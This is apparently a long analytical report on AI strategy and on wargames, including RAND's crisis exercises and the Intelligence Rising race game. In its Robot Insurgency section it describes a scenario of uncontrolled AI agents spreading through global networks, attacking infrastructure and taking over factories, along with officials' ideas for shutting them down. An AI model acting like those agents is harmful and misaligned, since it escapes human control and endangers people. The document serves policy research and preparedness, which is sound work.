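| Speed | A lead of a few years could decide who is safe. Get there first, or reach an agreement before anyone does. | A few years' lead fades. Take the time to make AI reliable enough for hospitals, banks and tax offices. |
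| Secrecy | Guard methods and trained models, and expect spies to get some of them anyway. | Publish, teach and agree on common standards, because millions of people have to learn to use the technology. |
| Spending | The largest data centres, protection against theft, perhaps a single government project. | Training for ordinary engineers and officials, computing power for universities and small firms, replacement of old systems. |

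The disagreement depends on how quickly other countries can copy a technology, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose country A invents a technology and brings it into another 2 percent of its economy each year. Country B obtains it three years later but spreads it at 4 percent a year. After *t* years A has reached 2*t* percent and B has reached 4(*t* − 3) percent, so B catches up in year six. If B has to wait ten years for the technology, it catches up only in year twenty, so slow copying favours the inventor.

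If both countries adopt the technology five times as fast, with the three-year delay, B still catches up in year six. But by the time B starts, A has transformed 30 percent of its economy, compared with 6 percent at the slower rate. Faster adoption makes the inventor's advantage larger while it lasts, and A might use those three years to stop B from ever catching up.

AI allows a compromise between secrecy and wide use that the atomic bomb did not. A company can let millions of people use a model over the internet without giving anyone its files, so a government can protect the files of the most dangerous models and still teach the whole civil service to use AI. The conflict over money is harder to avoid, because money spent on a data centre cannot also be spent on training engineers.

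### Adoption, copying and AI research

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests choosing a precedent according to AI's features. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, a broad international system like the one for nuclear technology may suit it. If it poses little risk, loose governance like the internet's may be enough. If it is dangerous and also easy to get, the governance of genetic engineering is the better model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the nuclear model partly because a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI's strategic value comes in degrees.

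Individuals have adopted AI faster than organisations have. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, little more than three years after the launch of ChatGPT. No earlier general-purpose technology spread that fast. In mid-2025, the US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that only about one American firm in ten was using AI to produce goods or services.

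Pruet and colleagues also calculated that the AI chips in the United States could produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They thought this capacity had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not good enough or because people had not learned to use them. Factory owners likewise first used electric motors just to replace a central steam engine, and gained much more once they rearranged their factories. One expert interviewed by Pruet and colleagues said that officials lacked a "visceral belief" in AI more than they lacked information about it. So far AI has followed Ding's pattern more closely than that of the atomic bomb, though on a shorter timetable.

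Competitors have copied AI advances quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI showed a model that did much better on hard problems by reasoning for longer before it answered. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well, and let anyone download it. That gap is near the fast end of Ord's range for leaks, and DeepSeek may not have needed espionage to achieve it. This is evidence against any plan that relies on a long lead in models already on sale. It is weaker evidence about models that companies keep to themselves. A country with few advanced chips can also run far fewer copies of any model it downloads.

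Whether AI speeds up AI research matters most, because a speed-up could overturn the lessons of both families. Uranium and electricity did not help people invent better versions of them. If AI helps people invent better AI, the leader's advantage might grow instead of fading, and the delay before B catches up in the worked example would lengthen every year.

There are strong signs that AI can do research. The newest models can solve very hard open problems in mathematics, as the NSA noted, and AI research consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments. AI companies already use their own models for much of their programming, but it is harder to say how much faster this makes them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they believed it had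 made them about 20 percent faster. Models have improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust what people report about their own speed.

The total speed-up also depends on how much of the work AI cannot speed up. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a factor of 100. If that factor applies to 90 percent of the work, progress becomes about nine times as fast, close to the tenfold rate they suppose. If it applies to only half, because researchers spend the other half of their time waiting for data centres and long training runs, progress becomes slightly less than twice as fast.

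The leading AI companies can measure how much of their time they spend waiting, and a government could ask them for this figure every few months. If it implied a ninefold speed-up, a finance ministry that had put most of its AI money into training engineers would have reason to move some of it to security and emergency planning. The ministry could reasonably leave its spending unchanged if the figure implied a twofold speed-up.

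## What wargames can and cannot show

History offers no close precedent for the telephone call Mitre describes, but officials can act out the decision in advance and see where it leads. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) explains how scholars can learn from such games. According to *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022), it defines a wargame by four features: human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that depend on what the players do. A game about a flood or a trade dispute would qualify, but a survey, a brainstorming session, a computer simulation or a game whose only players are language models would not.

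Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the three, has since found that historical material doesn't fit this definition neatly. She told the Hoover Institution, where she directs a wargaming programme, that people have used the label "wargame" for everything from board games to discussions of a crisis around a table. The reports on the Pentagon's Vietnam games of the 1960s open with a note that these were not wargames in the usual sense.

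Governments and researchers use wargames in several ways:

- In a discussion exercise, also called a seminar game or tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis and the players talk through what they would do.
- In a rule-bound game, fixed rules determine what each move achieves. Reddie, in *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, gives the example of Kriegsspiel, a Prussian map game whose inventor used data from the Napoleonic wars to work out the effect of each unit.
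- In an experimental game, researchers repeat one scenario, change a single factor and assign players to the different versions at random.

Both discussion exercises and rule-bound games can serve as experiments. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule-bound game in which three fictional countries trade, negotiate and fight on a map of hexagons. The researchers vary whether players have specialised nuclear weapons, such as very precise low-yield ones, to see if these make nuclear war more likely. Thousands of people have played the game. By contrast, organisers of seminar games almost never rerun a game with exactly the same scenario and starting conditions.

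### Building and playing a game

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Perhaps governments forgive the loss of a drone more easily, but Russia may also have reacted more strongly because the jet was its second loss in two months. Nobody can repeat the November incident with a drone in place of the jet. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) uses a game to compare responses to the two kinds of loss, and it illustrates the five steps that Tecott lists.

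1. Design: the researcher chooses what to vary. In four games the players learned that an enemy had shot down an unarmed American drone. In three, it had shot down a reconnaissance plane and killed the crew of four.
2. Players: Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to teams of three to five. Half had worked in air defence or drone operations.
3. Rules: each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. There was no opposing team.
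4. Scenario: a fictional country, Katunia, shoots down the aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Using invented countries meant that officers could speak freely without giving away secrets.
5. Data: note-takers recorded the discussions and afterwards asked every team the same questions.

Most games also need adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. If one side bombs an airfield, a control team decides how many aircraft survive. Tecott warns that adjudicators often work in a hurry and out of sight, and sometimes push a game in the direction they want. Lin-Greenberg avoided this by leaving out the opponent, but the players never found out how Katunia would have responded.

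All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," said an officer on one of the drone teams. But the crewed version also involved four deaths, which could have explained the difference. Lin-Greenberg separated the two factors with a survey of 158 American officers, who favoured a harsher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot survived.

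The survey confirmed the pattern, and the games helped explain it. Players who had lost a drone joked about it, but they also worried that doing nothing would invite another attack, so they proposed diplomatic protests and shows of force. Drones don't necessarily make crises safer overall. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expected little retaliation.

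### The International Crisis Wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a much larger experiment, which used 580 players in 115 teams to test whether weaknesses in the computer networks that control nuclear weapons would tempt states to fire first. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirs up an uprising and claims a disputed region. In the second it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

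Some teams had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such an attack against them. Others were in both situations or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (first scenario) | Used the cyberattack (second scenario) | Used nuclear weapons (second scenario) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
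| Cyberattack and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

Vulnerable teams in the game mostly held back, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work, although many theorists had expected fear to make a vulnerable state fire before it lost the ability to. Confidence in the cyberattack caused more trouble than fear did. Players tended to trust the attack and play down the weakness, even though the briefings described both in nearly identical words. Just over 30 percent of the teams without a cyberattack still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

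The figures for nuclear use depend on very few teams, since 21 percent of a group of about 29 is around six. The evidence of overconfidence comes from more teams. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on the cyberattack. Schneider and colleagues had deliberately made the cyberattack more powerful than they thought realistic, so the game shows what leaders might do if they believed they had such a weapon.

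This game also had no opponent and no adjudication, and its second scenario did not depend on what a team had done in the first. The players therefore never faced the consequences of their choices, although consequences are part of the definition that Schneider helped write. An opponent would have made the game more realistic but the 115 results much harder to compare.

### What repetition can establish

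If a ministry runs the same exercise four times and the players choose the same response every time, the 95 percent confidence interval for how often similar teams would choose it in the long run is still wide. The true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent. If that rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* runs end this way is *p*ⁿ. The interval leaves out any rate that would make a unanimous result less than 2.5 percent likely, and solving *p*⁴ = 0.025 gives the lower end of about 0.40. Ten unanimous runs give an interval from 69 to 100 percent, and the ministry would need about 35 to raise the lower end to 90 percent.

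These figures assume independent runs, but the runs share a scenario and often a facilitator, whose tone of voice may nudge every team the same way. A common approximation is that *n* runs whose results have a correlation of *r* provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent runs. If *r* is 0.2, the ministry learns about as much from ten runs as it would from 3.6 independent ones.

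Comparing two versions of a game can be more informative than either version alone. By the same method, Lin-Greenberg's results give a strike rate of 0 to 60 percent after the loss of a drone and 29 to 100 percent after the loss of a crewed plane. These intervals overlap and are almost too wide to be useful. But if the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, those three could be any of 35 possible combinations. The chance that they would be exactly the three teams that lost a crewed plane is therefore 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. Lin-Greenberg rightly considers the sample too small for firm statistical conclusions. Still, a shared scenario or facilitator distorts a comparison less than it distorts a single result, because it affects both versions.

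Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to use wargames to explain behaviour rather than predict it. Tecott thinks they undersell the method, since anyone who understands what causes a behaviour should be better at forecasting it. Tecott seems right about the direction of an effect. The drone games and the survey are a reason to expect a milder response when the next drone goes down, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a real government would strike.

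A wargame doesn't always need to be repeated, because one run is enough to show that something can go wrong. If players discover that no official has the legal power to delay a model's release, the ministry can check the law without running the exercise again.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

War on the Rocks describes an experiment on deterrence with 394 games and 1,090 players. Even with a sample this large, it is uncertain whether policymakers would behave as the players did. Running more games averages out the quirks of individual teams, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the game's design, because that mistake affects every run.

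Some mistakes come from the designers, who decide what the players know, which moves they can make and, through the adjudicators, which moves succeed. Others come from the choice of players. Lin-Greenberg's players were military personnel, who may care less about public opinion than elected politicians do. Schneider told the Hoover Institution that expertise matters most in technical games, and that in games of broad strategy her undergraduates play much like experienced officials. This helps researchers, who can recruit students easily, but it may also mean that the games are too simple for experience to help.

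Players' nationality can matter more than their experience. In one game that Schneider's team ran on two continents, South American officers were more likely than NATO players to attack an enemy's nuclear forces early. An American official may therefore portray a foreign leader inaccurately, and most games about a foreign crisis depend on someone portraying one well.

Lin-Greenberg notes that the low stakes of a wargame may make players more willing to take risks than they would be in a real crisis. If so, it is encouraging that 91 percent of teams in the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame did not use nuclear weapons. But players may also hold back because they want to look respectable in front of colleagues. Real leaders would be frightened and short of sleep, and Tecott considers it a leap to assume that they would think as the players do.

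Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to run Pentagon games during the Cold War, described another limit. However rigorous a person's analysis, he wrote, nobody can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling meant this partly as an argument for wargames, because an opponent may think of something the planner has missed. But a group of players can also miss things. Before the Second World War, the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a Pacific war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that, after those games, nothing in the real war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks, in which Japanese pilots deliberately crashed into ships. Playing more games would not have prepared the navy for suicide attacks if the idea never occurred to any of the players.

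### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

Exercises that came before real crises offer a different kind of test. They show how games go wrong and what governments do with the results, but not how often wargames are right, because the best known are famous for the disasters that followed.

Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran ten games, the SIGMA series, on the conflict in South-East Asia. The first game of 1964 took place from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about 15 players each, according to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). One team played the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and the Viet Cong (the communist insurgents in the South), and the third China. A control team judged the moves. The players in that year's two games included some of Washington's most senior officials, such as the CIA director John McCone, the air force chief Curtis LeMay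 and McGeorge Bundy.

In wargames about Vietnam, the American players bombed North Vietnam in gradually increasing steps, expecting it to back down, but it sent more troops south instead. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that games with different players, rules and scenarios kept ending in a long, costly war with political trouble at home. In the Hoover Institution's panel discussion *To War or Not to War* (2024), Ganz recalled that marines in the game landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965; the real landing was on 8 March. The games also involved more than 500,000 American troops and led to mass protests, as the real war later did.

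Several players were helping to plan the real war and could draw on their own intentions, which makes the match in dates less impressive. The failure of the bombing in the games was partly an assumption. RAND researchers had interviewed about 145 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors and concluded that the insurgents were highly motivated. According to Schneider, that study influenced the players on the communist side and the control team, which decided how well the Viet Cong withstood the bombs. The assumption turned out to be correct, but the games did not test it. A control team that believed in air power could have produced the opposite result.

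The historian Mark Moyar raised another objection at the panel, that the games mostly examined gradual bombing rather than the sudden, heavy attack the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted, so they could not show which would work better. Some of the scenarios were also far from what later happened. One 1966 game began with a famine-stricken North Vietnam agreeing to wind down the war. Because the games shared an organiser and many assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten separate forecasts would have been.

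The results changed some minds. McCone and George Ball lost confidence in bombing, and Ball also warned that America could fail in Vietnam as France had. In 1964 Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks on the North after a game had shown that they would not work. But LeMay, Bundy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, dismissed the games as useless or biased.

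It is unclear whether President Johnson saw the results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara's desk. But Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included the second game of 1964, thought the president had probably read them, according to *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985). He also admitted that the study had no other strategy to offer for preventing a communist victory. The game had discredited the policymakers' plan, but they felt they had no alternative, and that may explain their inaction better than any failure to deliver a report.

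Another explanation is that the games kept potential critics busy. William Bundy, an official and McGeorge's brother, later described the planning of spring 1964 as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. By the following summer the games had lost their purpose. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* (1965) dates that game to 26–30 July 1965. On 28 July, while it was still under way, President Johnson announced his decision to send many more troops. Senior officials then cut the session on the results from a few hours to 30 minutes.

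### Two pandemic exercises

In October 2016 about 950 people from British ministries, the health service, local emergency bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. They spent three days responding to an imaginary influenza pandemic in its seventh week. The official report concluded that the country's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Local officials doubted, for example, that social care could support all the patients hospitals would have to discharge. That became a serious problem when the coronavirus arrived in 2020.

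Because the exercise started in week seven, the players never had to try to stop the initial spread of the disease. They got no practice in mass testing, contact tracing or deciding whether to close the borders. British planners had considered the right kind of virus, a coronavirus, but in a smaller exercise that February, called Alice, rather than in their main one. Alice's participants had asked for a study of quarantine and self-isolation.

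The government acted on part of what it learned from Cygnus. Officials drafted emergency legislation that became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. But work on more than half of the report's 22 detailed lessons was still unfinished when the pandemic began, partly because ministers had reassigned staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran the exercise Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, with 12 states and many federal agencies. In its scenario, travellers carry a new influenza out of China, and it kills 586,000 Americans. Participants found that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not make enough masks and ventilators. All three problems recurred in 2020. The exercise missed other problems because its scenario used influenza, for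 which the United States already had antiviral drugs and vaccine factories. When the coronavirus arrived, the country had no proven treatment and, for several crucial weeks, no reliable test it could use widely.

Both exercises simulated the wrong disease, but their most useful findings still held because they were about the government itself. The main SIGMA finding, by contrast, depended on how North Vietnam would react, which the control team had to guess. An exercise about the million-programmers call is likely to have the same strength and weakness. Even if the players are quite wrong about what the model can do, they could discover that two agencies each expect the other to answer the phone. But any finding that depends on the model's abilities would rest on a guess.

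Such a discovery helps only if someone then resolves the problem. The draft report on Crimson Contagion is dated October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. That left too little time to build mask factories but enough to decide which agency would lead. The health department was in charge until mid-March 2020, when the White House handed the job to the emergency-management agency with the outbreak already under way.

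## Wargames about advanced AI with human players

Governments learned more about themselves than about the disease from the pandemic exercises. Designers of advanced AI exercises have to invent even more of the threat, because no government has been through an advanced AI crisis. They have built two main kinds of game. In a crisis exercise, the players form one government and advise its leader during an emergency. In a race game, teams playing rival governments and companies compete over several years of game time to build the most powerful AI.

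### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's crisis exercises seat ten to 16 people as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. An exercise takes two hours and the players need no preparation, so RAND can run the same scenario many times with busy people. Smith and colleagues describe the steps:

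1. An expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future. Politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.
2. The players discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.
3. In the second turn the expert returns with news, which is usually bad. The players make new recommendations and reconsider their earlier ones. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.
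4. RAND analysts go through the notes of each session. They look for the judgements on which the discussion depended, the response capabilities the players wished they had, and the playbooks they wanted somebody to write.

By October 2025 RAND had run 52 of these sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. RAND has since said that it has run hundreds of simulations. Its reports on the scenarios called Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover only 20 sessions in total. Girven said that RAND would also report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. He promised that RAND would eventually combine the lessons of different scenarios, but it does not seem to have done so yet.

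RAND writes the second turn in advance, so the players' recommendations do not change what happens next. These exercises hardly qualify as wargames under Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' definition, which requires outcomes to depend on the players. The format suits RAND's purpose of learning what officials would want to know and have, but it cannot show whether their decisions would work.

### Checking what a company claims

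In Two Moonshots, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support. This is close to Mitre's imagined telephone call, except for the request for support.

RAND ran the scenario six times. Predd and colleagues found that the players wanted the government to be able to check both claims itself. The players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggestions went further, such as giving AI laboratories access to classified data.

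The players' fears shaped their advice. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Others worried more about AI's dangers to humanity and were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage made more aggressive recommendations, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

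This fits the game-theory models, in which a bigger prize for racing alone makes restraint harder to justify. But the players' beliefs may not have caused their recommendations. Players who already wanted a hard line on China might have been more easily convinced that an advantage would last. RAND could test this by telling randomly chosen groups that experts expect the lead to last three months, and telling the others ten years. Schneider and colleagues varied what their teams knew about cyberattacks in much the same way.

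*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded the company that developed it.

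The officials could not reliably measure the model's risks, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. The developer had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. Their government did too, because acting against the company meant admitting its own failure and damaging a strategic asset. The American players in Two Moonshots were deciding whether to support a company, and the European exercise shows a problem such support could later create.

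In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download and run. Pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer achieve much, since the criminals could switch to the new model. The scripted second turn is useful because it shows that a plan that depends on one company's cooperation can stop working within days.

Shamir and colleagues report that the players spent time they could have used to respond debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. The players wanted thresholds agreed in advance and a review of which infrastructure was most exposed to AI-enabled attacks. They found specific advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than a general warning or saying nothing. They also thought governments could use public funding and contracts to make developers share information.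 They continued to debate whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries.

Most of these findings are about the government itself, as were the most useful lessons of the pandemic exercises, so they do not depend on FlowGPT being a good forecast. The sessions are less useful for comparing Europeans with Americans, because RAND gave the two groups different crises.

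### An attack with no known author

In Robot Insurgency, the players have to respond to an attack before they know who is behind it. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents (systems that can pursue tasks without supervision) that nobody controls. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

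RAND ran four sessions over two months, starting in spring 2025. The player counts come from Smith and colleagues, and the totals are sums of those counts.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
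| Junior analysts, from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 were in the last run. The third run had one current or former official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Analysts may understand AI better than most cabinet members, but fewer of them know from experience how long it takes two departments to agree. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs a point came up in. A point from all four runs is more credible than one from two unspecified runs, because it must have come up in the run with only officials.

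All four groups argued about who was behind the attack, and the answer mattered because the best responses excluded one another:

- If China had done it, the players saw an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
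- If a rogue AI had done it, the United States and China would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

The president's most important choice in the first turn is whether to confront China or work with it, because a government can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help with a joint emergency. Let *q* be the probability that China launched the attack, *C* the harm from wrongly confronting China and *W* the harm from wrongly cooperating with it. Confrontation does less expected harm only if *qW* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which means *q* > *C*/(*C* + *W*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the president needs to be more than 50 percent sure that China launched the attack before confronting it. If a mistaken confrontation is three times as harmful, because the agents keep spreading while two armed forces prepare to fight,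 the threshold rises to 75 percent.

Better attribution is most useful when it could move the estimate across that threshold. If analysts are already 95 percent sure that China is innocent, another day of work is unlikely to change the decision.

The three possibilities can also overlap. Suppose the agents had escaped by accident from a Chinese laboratory. Investigators could correctly trace them to China, but confronting China could still be a mistake, since it would also be a victim and might know best how to stop them. The players wanted ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from an attack. A president would also need to know whether the owner still had any control over the agent.

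The players looked for no-regret actions that would help regardless of who was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening cyber defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Stronger defences are clearly a no-regret action, but isolating a data centre may not be, because hospitals and payment systems could depend on it. The players asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects of emergency measures, so they did not yet know which measures would do little harm.

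All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable. To list the infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the critical sectors that the Department of Homeland Security had already defined. Private companies own many of the machines, and some machines come from abroad. Some players proposed physical off switches, because a hacked robot might ignore an instruction sent over the network. Two groups discussed putting such switches in many products and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

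In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. All four wanted a back channel to China to be set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what the public should do but did not agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

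Many players commented that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible by then. They reached that conclusion mostly because the scenario had already placed the agents in networks around the world. Officials who caught an escaped AI on a few hundred rented computers would have a much easier job. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how a loss of control would happen, and say they emphasised it because the harm could be so large.

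Agreement between the four groups is also limited evidence, because there were only four runs and all used the same scenario, with small changes by RAND. The runs still give a government useful things to check, such as whether anyone can reach the right people in Beijing when the phones are down.

### A virus made with AI

In the Viral Uplift scenario, a virus that someone created with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

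The players disagreed about whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely, and about whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. These questions are linked because watching people might be enough if only a few skilled groups could turn a model's advice into a weapon. If AI let thousands of people do it, no intelligence agency could watch them all, and limits on the models would matter more. Stricter limits would also hinder legitimate research and business, which was another source of disagreement.

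The players gave better biological surveillance and early warning the highest priority among the capabilities they wanted. It would detect natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones, so it is valuable even if AI adds little to the danger. This makes it about as close to a no-regret action as anything in the RAND reports. The scenario probably led the players to rank it so high, though, since people who have just heard about a spreading virus will wish they had known sooner. Early warning also does little about the other half of the scenario, the rush to acquire weapons. For that, the players wanted better monitoring of who was obtaining what, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence.

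Shenk and colleagues told their players that AI had helped someone make such a virus, so the exercise provides no evidence on whether AI could really do this. Robot Insurgency likewise takes it as given that AI agents have escaped, so it provides no evidence on whether they could.

### Playing the race itself

Intelligence Rising is a game in which the players cause their own crises, whereas in the RAND exercises the crisis comes from outside. Its designers, most of them British and American academics, began with free-form role-play in 2017 and produced a structured version in 2019. They intend it as a way to explore possible futures and make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI.

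The main source is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), which covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. There are usually four teams: the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn represents about two years and goes roughly like this:

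1. The teams negotiate. Each then chooses up to two policy actions of its own invention, such as a treaty, a blockade or a hacking operation, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It may keep its choices secret.
2. All the teams commit themselves without seeing the others' moves. The facilitator then works out the results, using dice, personal judgement and each team's scores for money and for "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power.
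3. Successful research moves a team along a technology tree, a chart of which advances make others possible. It ends in AI with effects on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolution.
4. New AI products bring problems such as disinformation. If nobody deals with them, they reduce global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.
5. A team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Earlier safety research makes a good result more likely.

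A typical game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and "it just doesn't work". RAND's games take two hours because players do not have to deal with the results of their decisions.

Companies in the game nearly always raced each other when their research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners on it near the end. Governments mostly reacted to problems caused by AI that companies had already released. Some were still dealing with misinformation when the companies were close to building the most advanced AI. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events, and it often surprised a leading team late in the game. In quite a few games, the bloc in second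 place attacked the leader to stop it, usually with cyberattacks but sometimes with armed force. A few games ended with the use of nuclear weapons.

The American and Chinese teams rarely agreed to slow down or to build advanced AI together. When they did, at least one party usually broke the agreement. Agreements negotiated in a hurry at the end did particularly badly. The best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections. Pausing development before AGI to check its safety also tended to help, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect such caution is less realistic.

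No team that had the most advanced AI ready ever delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. This is the most striking result, because many of the players worked on AI safety or knew a lot about it, and nearly every game had at least one team that championed safety. It suggests that competition can lead people to act against their own opinions. A less worrying explanation is that the players had spent four hours building an AI and wanted to see what would happen when they deployed it.

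### Results that come from the rules

Some of these patterns were partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies would race ahead and create problems for governments unless governments acted early. Governments falling behind in the game shows that players usually failed to overcome this difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that real governments would face it.

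Under the game's safety rule, the danger grows with the number of teams that deploy the most advanced AI. Each team rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the world has an 80 percent chance of avoiding that ending when one team deploys, but only about 51 percent (0.8³) when three do. The 80 percent figure is invented, and the calculation treats the risks as independent. In reality, three companies might use the same safety method and succeed or fail together. A safe system might also help contain an unsafe one.

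Players may have broken agreements partly because a game has to end. A player who cheats in the last turn can't be punished afterwards, so anyone who expects cheating then has less reason to be honest in the turn before. Facilitators also sometimes asked each party in private whether it wished to comply or defect, which may have given some players the idea of defecting. Real governments usually expect to deal with each other again. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the first superintelligence could bring permanent dominance, the real race would also have something like a last turn. How seriously to take the broken agreements therefore depends on how large the first-mover advantage is, which theorists dispute.

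Differences between countries in the game depend heavily on the facilitators. A Chinese team could nationalise a company fairly easily, while an American team had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts. Those checks seem reasonable, but they make the greater ease of nationalisation in China an assumption of the game. Other behaviour came from the players. Those representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat together and planned jointly without being told to.

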